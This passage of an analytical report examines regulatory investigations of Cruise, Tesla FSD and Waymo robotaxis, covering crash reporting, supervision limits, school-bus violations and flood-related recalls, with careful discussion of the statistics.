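Cruise also had to file written crash reports with NHTSA that described what happened after the impact. Its one-day and ten-day reports both omitted the dragging. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and a deputy general counsel who did know approved it. The paralegal filed the second without any lawyer's review. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the first report, so the agency already had footage of the dragging, but the official account remained incomplete for a month.

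Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. That finding needs some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also pointed out that the firm's clients included GM and that the report omits GM's internal discussions.

### The suspension, the penalties and GM's exit

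On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a human driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. It paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later and filed the recall on November 2. The recall's software update would have kept the taxi stationary after the impact, but it did not address how the taxi approached the pedestrian. In October, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, prompted by two crash reports and two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

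Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* for the incomplete crash reports. Cruise had also found four earlier reports that needed more detail. The order required the company to report regularly, for at least two years, on its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations, and on the measures it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service. NHTSA would then receive information about the cars' behavior without waiting for another serious crash.

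In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a criminal charge against Cruise for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise admitted submitting the false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient conclusion about intent.

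In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and moved its technical work to driver assistance. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so it is unclear how much the crash contributed to the decision.

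## Tesla's supervised driving software in poor visibility and at junctions

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that can handle most of a trip. The owner chooses a destination, and the car steers, accelerates and brakes to get there, responding to pedestrians, traffic lights and local speed limits, according to InsideEVs. It uses only cameras to view the road. The owner must watch the road throughout and step in when the software makes a mistake. The Tempe operator had the same job, but FSD owners do it without training or pay.

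NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, which makes the driver responsible even for traffic violations the car commits. That classification doesn't show whether an ordinary person can supervise the system well.

### How well people supervise a capable system

Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to respond to a stationary car or garbage bag in its path. Twenty-one people, or 28 percent, hit the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. The drivers who crashed had expected too much of the car, since people who can see an obstacle may still assume that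 the car will deal with it.

Owners on a regular commute may do better than drivers on a test track because they know how their car behaves, or worse because months without trouble encourage automation complacency, as in Tempe. Cameras that check where a driver is looking can't detect this misplaced trust.

Even a driver who recognizes the problem needs time to take over. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average. They were slower with a phone or other device in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practiced. Some drivers take much longer than average. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator with no reason to hurry took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

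In most such experiments, the car asks the person to take over. FSD may give no warning, in which case the driver must also notice that something is wrong. Both of NHTSA's main investigations of FSD are largely about FSD's warnings to drivers. The table gives the figures from the agency's documents.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 17, 2024 | October 7, 2025 |
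| Vehicles covered | 3,203,754 | 2,882,566 |
| Incidents | 9 | 58 |
| Crashes | 9 | 14 |
| People injured | 1 | 23 |
| People killed | 1 | 0 |

The vehicle counts are estimates of how many cars have FSD, so they show how many a defect could affect but not how often it occurs.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Until 2021, Tesla's cars combined cameras with radar, which works through fog and dust. When the company began to drop radar that year, it sent its cars a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough. Without radar, safety in poor visibility depends on several things happening in order.

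Low sun can wash out part of the camera image, while fog and dust hide distant objects before near ones. The software then has to detect that the image has become unreliable. This is difficult because a patch with no visible vehicle may show an empty road or a vehicle hidden in the glare. Software that treats the two alike will drive on as if the road were empty. If the software does detect the problem, it has to warn the driver early enough for them to respond.

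NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD software can fail to recognize poor visibility and to warn drivers in time. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

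At 65 mph, a car covers about 29 meters a second, so a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs roughly 140 meters to stop. If a stationary vehicle is ahead, the alert must come nearly five seconds before the car would reach it. In fog that hides everything beyond 100 meters, an alert triggered by detecting the stationary vehicle would come too late at that speed, so either the poor visibility itself has to trigger the alert or the car has to slow down.

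An attentive driver can see fog without an alert, but cannot see the camera's image. The sun may blind a camera behind the windshield while the driver, shaded by a visor, sees well enough. The driver also cannot tell that the software has stopped detecting the car in front unless the display shows it or the car fails to slow down.

The one death in this investigation occurred in a crash on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an improved detection system the next day. The timing suggests the crash prompted the work, though the agency does not say so. It is also unclear when Tesla learned that FSD had been on. In 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into why Tesla had apparently not been reporting crashes promptly, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

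Tesla concluded that the improved detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said a "direct photon-counting" technique had eliminated glare problems. This technique may be separate from the improved detection system, and it would not help with fog or dust. By March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent out the detection update or which cars had it.

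Nine crashes are few for a system in more than three million cars, and not enough to show how often the problem occurs. But Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and the agency believes this could have led to underreporting.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage that can precede a recall. A second NHTSA document with the same title (2026) expands the case from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. The analysis appears to be still open as of December 2026.

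### Red lights and wrong lanes

The traffic violations that NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 can occur at any junction on a clear day, when a driver has less reason to be careful than in poor visibility. In six crashes that Tesla reported, a car with FSD on entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. There were also 18 complaints and one media report of cars that ran a red light, failed to stop fully or showed the wrong signal color on the display.

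The agency also has reports of cars that turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs. Others went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports describe more than one violation. Many are owners' allegations, which the agency had not verified when it opened the case.

At least some of the cars seem to have stopped at the red light and then set off again. This mistake is hard for a driver to catch, because the stop suggests that the software has detected the light. A car accelerating gently, at 2 m/s², travels about 7 meters in 2.7 seconds, which is roughly enough to take it past the crosswalk and into the path of cross traffic before a typical driver has responded. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's unexpected maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning they leave no real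 opportunity to intervene.

The cause could lie in perception, such as mistaking a red light for green, or in the choice of action. The display is only an auxiliary output of Tesla's network, so it could show a red light correctly while the car drives through it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that December, should help distinguish the two causes. NHTSA requests a timeline for every alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation, with the signal the software perceived, its planned movement, its alerts and the driver's inputs. Tesla must also state whether an attentive driver could have prevented the outcome.

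The letter also requires Tesla to report how many miles were driven each month with FSD on. Without those figures, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether a growing number of complaints means worse software or more driving. By the time of the letter, NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October, but publicity about the investigation may have encouraged owners to complain.

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests a reproducible fault, whereas a single owner's complaint about a red light could reflect an inattentive driver or a poor memory. NHTSA worked with Maryland's transportation authority and state police to examine the problem, and Tesla has since taken action to address it at that intersection. NHTSA's document does not describe what Tesla changed, so it is unclear whether the change also helped at similar intersections elsewhere.

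Stop signs pose a similar problem. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, killing Stephen Field, 82, and that Tesla's own data confirmed the car's driver assistance was on. The system may have been FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler product. Basic Autopilot mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, so if it was on, missing the stop sign may not have been a malfunction.

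NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations also appears to be still open in December 2026.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a brick house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using driver assistance, and early headlines described a crash in self-driving mode.

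Tesla denied that its software was responsible. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said the driver had overridden FSD by fully pressing the accelerator, reached 73 mph and kept pressing after the impact, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, added that FSD "drives slowly through neighbourhood streets".

The NTSB's preliminary findings support the main part of Tesla's account. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on July 15, the driver had engaged FSD, but data from the car show that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit that ended in a mandatory right turn. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

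The driver's statement and Tesla's can both be true, because FSD was on and the driver sped up the car by pressing the accelerator. The data do not show why he pressed it. According to ABC News, the police report noted that he was not drunk. It is also unclear what the software was doing with the steering in the last seconds, or whether the car warned him. Another question is whether a driver-assistance system should accept full acceleration toward the end of a street, though an ordinary car would have accepted it too.

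Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and the driver, claiming that the company was at least partly responsible, according to ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026). ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reported that police arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge in early July. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash, and NHTSA has opened a special crash investigation.

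The Katy crash shows why crash statistics need careful interpretation. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. This rule prevents a company from excluding a crash because its software switched off just before impact, but it also means the total includes crashes in which the driver had overridden the system.

### Tesla's safety figures

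Those totals are rising. Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 236 reported crashes in July 2026, a monthly record, and four were fatal, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal US crashes from partly redacted federal records. A crash's inclusion in these records does not prove that the software caused it, and if more cars used FSD for more miles, crashes would increase even if the software improved.

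Tesla defends FSD by saying that cars using it have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, quotes this figure. The main objection is that the average US driver has an older car than the average Tesla owner, often without automatic emergency braking, and drives on a different mix of roads. Owners can also turn FSD off when conditions look difficult. A fairer test would compare the same models on the same kinds of road, in the same weather, with FSD on and off.

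Every mile in the figure also had a human supervisor, so it measures the person and the software together. If owners prevent most of FSD's mistakes, the combined record could be excellent even if the software alone would be dangerous. The figure may still be useful to someone deciding whether to use FSD attentively, but it is poor evidence that the same software can drive a taxi unsupervised.

Motorhead argues that the record is also getting worse. From January to September 2026, crashes with a deployed airbag rose 186 percent from a year earlier to 414 on city streets, and 160 percent to 536 on highways. The combined total rose from about 350 to 950. Motorhead says crashes rose faster than miles, and points to more city driving, which is harder. City streets accounted for 42 percent of FSD miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36 percent the previous November.

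That shift is too small to be the main explanation. Even if a city mile were three times as risky as a highway mile, the shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7 percent. Highway crashes also rose nearly as steeply as city crashes. Most of the increase must come from more driving, more complete reporting or a real decline in safety. The monthly mileage data that NHTSA has demanded would help show how much each contributed.

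### Driverless taxis and the Cybercab

Tesla's taxis test the software more directly, because some have nobody in the car to correct it. On September 3, 2026, the company began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is an inquiry into certification paperwork, not crashes. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, many of which assume that a car has manual controls. The agency wants to see the technical data behind Tesla's certification and to know how far the company relied on judging certain standards inapplicable to the Cybercab. The answer could affect whether Tesla may keep the car on the road, but it will reveal little about how well the software drives.

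Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. Most of the eight crashes were minor, and in some, such as a rear-end collision in traffic, another driver hit the Cybercab. The most worrying was a 53 mph collision with a passenger car in Florida; the report lists the injuries as unknown.

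The severity labels can be misleading. One Austin crash at 5 mph led to hospital treatment. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a Dallas event as a minor injury with hospitalization. In that event, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone, and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. A count of "injury crashes" would include the pothole event alongside a collision with a pedestrian.

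Tesla's taxis of all models have had more than 40 reported incidents. Forty incidents over the ten million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced in December is one per 250,000 miles, but over the one million miles without a safety monitor that it announced in September, it is one per 25,000. The estimate changes tenfold depending on which mileage figure is used, and neither version is sound, because the incidents and the miles cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of driving.

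In several of the crashes, a remote operator had taken control of the car, which goes beyond the advice given in remote assistance. Loynds notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that went well would not produce a crash report. Motorhead counts five such takeovers and questions whether Tesla's taxis deserve to be called Level 4. Five failures can't settle that, but they show that remote driving adds its own risk, often at walking pace around poles and dumpsters. Measuring that risk would require Tesla to publish its total number of takeovers.

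Another warning, involving no crashes, is a petition that NHTSA received on September 23. It alleges that Tesla's taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones and links to three videos as evidence. On October 9, NHTSA opened a review to decide whether the allegation merits a full investigation.

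## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm, called the stop arm. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop and wait (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Children may be crossing in front of the bus, hidden from approaching cars. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past buses with their stop arms out, mostly in Austin, Texas, and in Atlanta. Waymo traced the behavior to a software update and recalled 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions, but its cars continued to pass buses after the recall, at least once for an unrelated reason.

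### How an update turned an older feature into a hazard

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from delaying priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. If the software classifies the car as blocking one, the car moves. This helps when, for example, a taxi has stopped across the path of a city bus that is trying to pull out. The feature was not new, and according to Waymo it had not previously sent cars past school buses.

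The release of August 20, 2025, changed a different component, the one that predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The planner then received conflicting inputs, an extended stop arm and an apparent need to clear the way, and it moved the car.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the feature makes the car move whenever the software estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a bus is trying to set off. If a new prediction method raises the estimate for a bus with its stop arm out from 10 percent to 60 percent, the feature will start acting at school bus stops, even though no engineer has changed its code. This could happen even if the new method is more accurate for traffic in general. Waymo has not published its actual figures, and its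 software may not use a single threshold.

The underlying mistake predated the update. The software ranked getting out of the way above waiting for the stop arm, which did no harm as long as the two didn't conflict. They should never conflict at a school bus, because the bus won't leave until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, as Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Waymo's fix changed the ranking, so a car waiting for a school bus stays put even if it seems to be in the way. This should last longer than a correction to the predictions alone, which a later update could undo.

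Testing each component separately could easily miss such a fault. Waymo had not changed the priority-vehicle feature, and the new predictions may have scored well on average. Engineers had to test the whole system at a stopped school bus to find the fault, keep the bus there long enough for the wrong judgment to arise, and check that the car stayed until the stop arm folded away. The recall report does not explain why Waymo's testing missed the fault. If the cars already had Waymo's validation layer, which checks paths against traffic laws, that layer did not block these paths.

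NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, the month before the release. Koopman argues that most of those miles are weak evidence about the current software because the cars drove them on earlier versions. He is right where school buses are concerned, since earlier driving could not show how the August release would treat them. But an update usually leaves most of a car's behavior much the same, so the older miles are still some evidence about the current software.

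### From the first event to the recall

The table combines Waymo's chronology with the dates of NHTSA's and the Austin school district's actions.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds with the stop arm still out. Waymo later identifies this as the first known event |
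| October | Waymo's engineers analyze a rising rate of such events, find the cause and develop a fix |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation, PE25013 |
| October 29 | The Austin school district writes to Waymo about 12 violations |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet in stages |
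| November 20 | The district reports 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

Also on September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then turned across the front of the bus and drove down its left side, past the stop arm. A news report about it prompted NHTSA's investigation. The Atlanta incident may be the event in Waymo's chronology, although Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA describes one that stopped.

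Waymo said that the Atlanta bus was blocking a driveway a Waymo car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That may explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car kept going after it came around the front of the bus.

Waymo took 38 days from its first known event to decide on a hotfix, and another 18 to finish installing it. Its field monitoring picked up that first event, in which a car rolled past a bus at 5 mph, but a single event like that can look like a one-off. The company began its analysis because the rate of events was rising. Deciding when a handful of events amounts to a rising rate is a statistical problem.

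Koopman believes that Waymo acted only under public pressure, but the dates don't show whether this is true. Waymo decided on the hotfix 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation and one day after the district's letter, but by then its engineers had already found the cause and developed the change. Waymo's chronology does not give the day in October when they started.

According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and mails a ticket to the registered owner of any vehicle that passes a stop arm. Waymo is the registered owner of its taxis, so the tickets also gave it evidence of the violations. The district was slow to notice the pattern. Its bus drivers had not reported the cars, and its police found the violations by reviewing video after the Atlanta event, according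 to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

On November 5, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had made "certain software updates". The district replied on November 20, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five more violations had followed, one with a student still in the road, and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But the latest violation happened on November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software, so the violations are weak evidence that the hotfix had failed. Waymo's letter offered little reassurance either, because Waymo sent it on the first day of the installation.

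Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo on November 24 to ask whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one. The recall report describes a single hotfix, which Waymo had installed on every affected car before filing, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Koopman, however, counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes.

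### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between September 25 and November 14. The district counted 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The totals may differ partly because the district's count starts five weeks earlier, when most of Waymo's fleet probably did not have the August release yet. Any violations in those weeks probably had another cause.

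The rest of the gap may exist because Waymo counted only citations for the recalled behavior, in which a car stopped or began to stop for the bus and then went on. Journalists at the Austin station KXAN reviewed the district's videos and found that some of the cars had not stopped. Others had passed the bus's first stop arm and stopped abruptly beside the bus, just before the second arm. A car that never slowed down cannot have waited for the bus and then calculated that it was in the way. Koopman makes the same objection and concludes that Waymo's explanation does not match many of the videos.

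Waymo's cars therefore seem to have had at least one other fault, which made them fail to stop in the first place. Waymo may have been working on that fault too, because the November release included other improvements around school buses that the recall report does not describe. Its engineers had been studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which implies that some cars had passed buses before the August release.

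Events after November 17 are better evidence about the fix. On December 1, a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On December 19, another Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus.

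In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo later said it had been collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests it was now also trying to improve how the cars recognize a bus's signals, a perception problem. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test.

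By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations. Five came in the eight weeks after the update, so it did not end the problem. The rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.6, and the update probably helped, though school holidays explain part of the drop and such small numbers vary by chance.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was driving east in clear weather on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

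The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle went past, this time in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. No crash occurred.

The November fix could not have prevented this. In the recalled defect, the software prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped correctly and requested help, but a human assistant wrongly reported that there was no active school bus to wait for. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software had classified the car as blocking the bus, and correcting its priorities would not help after such a report.

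The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either part. The assistant may also have had a poor image or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was inactive. A shortage of assistants could also make them rush their answers.

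Waymo's procedure seems to have let one assistant's answer decide whether the car passed the bus. The mistaken "No" sent an empty taxi past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have made it wait a little longer. Waymo could therefore require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until its cameras show the stop arm folding away. Either rule would cause some needless waiting at parked buses.

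The remote confirmation that Koopman proposed after the Cruise crash could fail in the same way, because it also depends on what the assistant can see and how the software phrases the question.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about this risk almost six weeks earlier, in a letter dated December 3 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency asked what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses and what criteria an assistant used to let a car proceed. School Bus Fleet has since reported that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

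The NTSB opened its investigation of the Austin events on January 23. It later added a March 25 event, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

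### Waymo's refusal to stop at school hours

In November, the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Waymo told KXAN that the update had meaningfully improved its cars' performance.

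There is a reasonable case for that refusal. According to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the company says its cars have 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the same cities. If so, taking them off the road for eight hours a day would move some riders into cars that are generally more dangerous to pedestrians. Waymo also said in the recall report that the cars' sensors remained fully functional as the cars passed buses, but no sensor on the car can reliably detect a child behind a bus.

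An average over all driving also reveals little about one situation. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. By that standard, Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it had solved the problem. Waymo could have done so and kept the safety benefit of its other driving. Saving more people overall would justify being worse in a few rare situations only if the danger could not be removed without losing the benefit.

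Koopman writes that Waymo could have avoided school bus stops at their scheduled times, treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or put safety drivers in the cars. Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Some of these measures would have kept most of the taxi service running, but as far as Koopman knows, Waymo adopted none of them.

Waymo also defended itself by comparing its cars with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the November update had made its cars better than people around school buses. That is a low standard, since an association of state school-transportation directors estimates, from surveys, that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's.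 Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and late November, and Waymo's 19 were less than 0.3 percent of the total.

But Koopman estimates that Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city, so 24 violations come to 12 for every 100 cars, compared with roughly one for every 100 human drivers. His figures are rough, and he does not allow for how much more a taxi drives. By NHTSA's estimates from October 2025, a Waymo car covered about 1,000 miles a week, more than four times as much as a person who drives 12,000 miles a year. Comparing violations per mile would shrink the gap from about tenfold to two- or threefold. Excluding the miles taxis drive late at night, when no school buses are out, would widen it again.

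A fair comparison of Waymo and human drivers would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide. Dividing Austin's violations by that figure would understate the failure rate, since most of the encounters presumably happened in other cities, where buses may not have cameras. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how often each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that rate, Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers remains unproven, and judging by the Austin numbers, it was probably false in the fall of 2025.

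People also seem to learn from the tickets. The Austin school district's police say that about 98 percent of the drivers the district cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. No single driver covers as much road as Waymo's fleet, so it would be unfair to treat the fleet as one driver with 24 offenses. But all the cars run similar software, so one good correction should fix the whole fleet at once, which makes the violations after November more worrying than the total.

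### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, nearly three-quarters of the company's vehicles, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

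This does not show that the cars got worse. Only about nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the August release and the end of the hotfix installation, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. NHTSA had also defined the behavior in its December letter to include any passing of a bus with its stop arm out, so an event like the one on January 12 would count even though its cause was different. Still, NHTSA describes "a large number of reported incidents", and if most of them came after the fix, Waymo had at best solved part of the problem.

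Because the total is confidential, "most" could mean a dozen incidents or a hundred. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found only eight citations from the Austin district in the public part of the filing, far fewer than the district's own count, and could not explain the difference. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by late January, according to Blad.

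Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. Austin recorded about 0.6 violations a week just after the fix. At that rate, there would have been around 12 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so having none would be good news and unlikely to be luck alone.

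However, the claim comes only from Waymo, and a city without cameras on its buses may issue no citations no matter how often the cars pass them. Austin's camera records would be the best check, because they cover every bus in the district and do not depend on witnesses or Waymo.

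## Waymo in flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, 2026

In April 2026, while NHTSA was still investigating the school bus violations, one Waymo car drove into floodwater and six others drove into closed freeway work zones. In both cases Waymo first limited where its cars could drive and worked on the software afterward. It took its cars off freeways in May and put them back in June with updated software. By October the cars were entering closed lanes again, and in November California barred them from its freeways.

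### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road where the water was too deep to cross. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles it could then run without a driver, because on faster roads they might slow for such water but not stop, and could go out of control after entering it.

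Detecting a hazard and responding to it correctly are separate abilities. In Tempe, Uber's software never determined that a pedestrian was crossing the road, so its later stages had little chance of responding correctly. The Waymo car's perception software supplied a warning about the water, but the car drove in. A test that scored only whether the software detected the water would have missed the defect.

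The recall report doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. Stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, which may be why the defect was limited to faster roads. Slowing is also often a sensible response to something uncertain, because it gives the sensors time for a better look, but this helps little with floodwater. Cameras and lidar mostly register the surface, which can look the same over six inches of water as over three feet. The car may therefore have reached the edge with no better estimate of the depth than when it began to slow.

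By then the car could probably still have stopped. At 15 mph, for example, a car braking moderately at 3 m/s² stops in about 7.5 meters. But the car had no rule requiring it to stop if it couldn't rule out deep water by the time it got there.

The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather rules and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one. Waymo had said that it was developing a final remedy.

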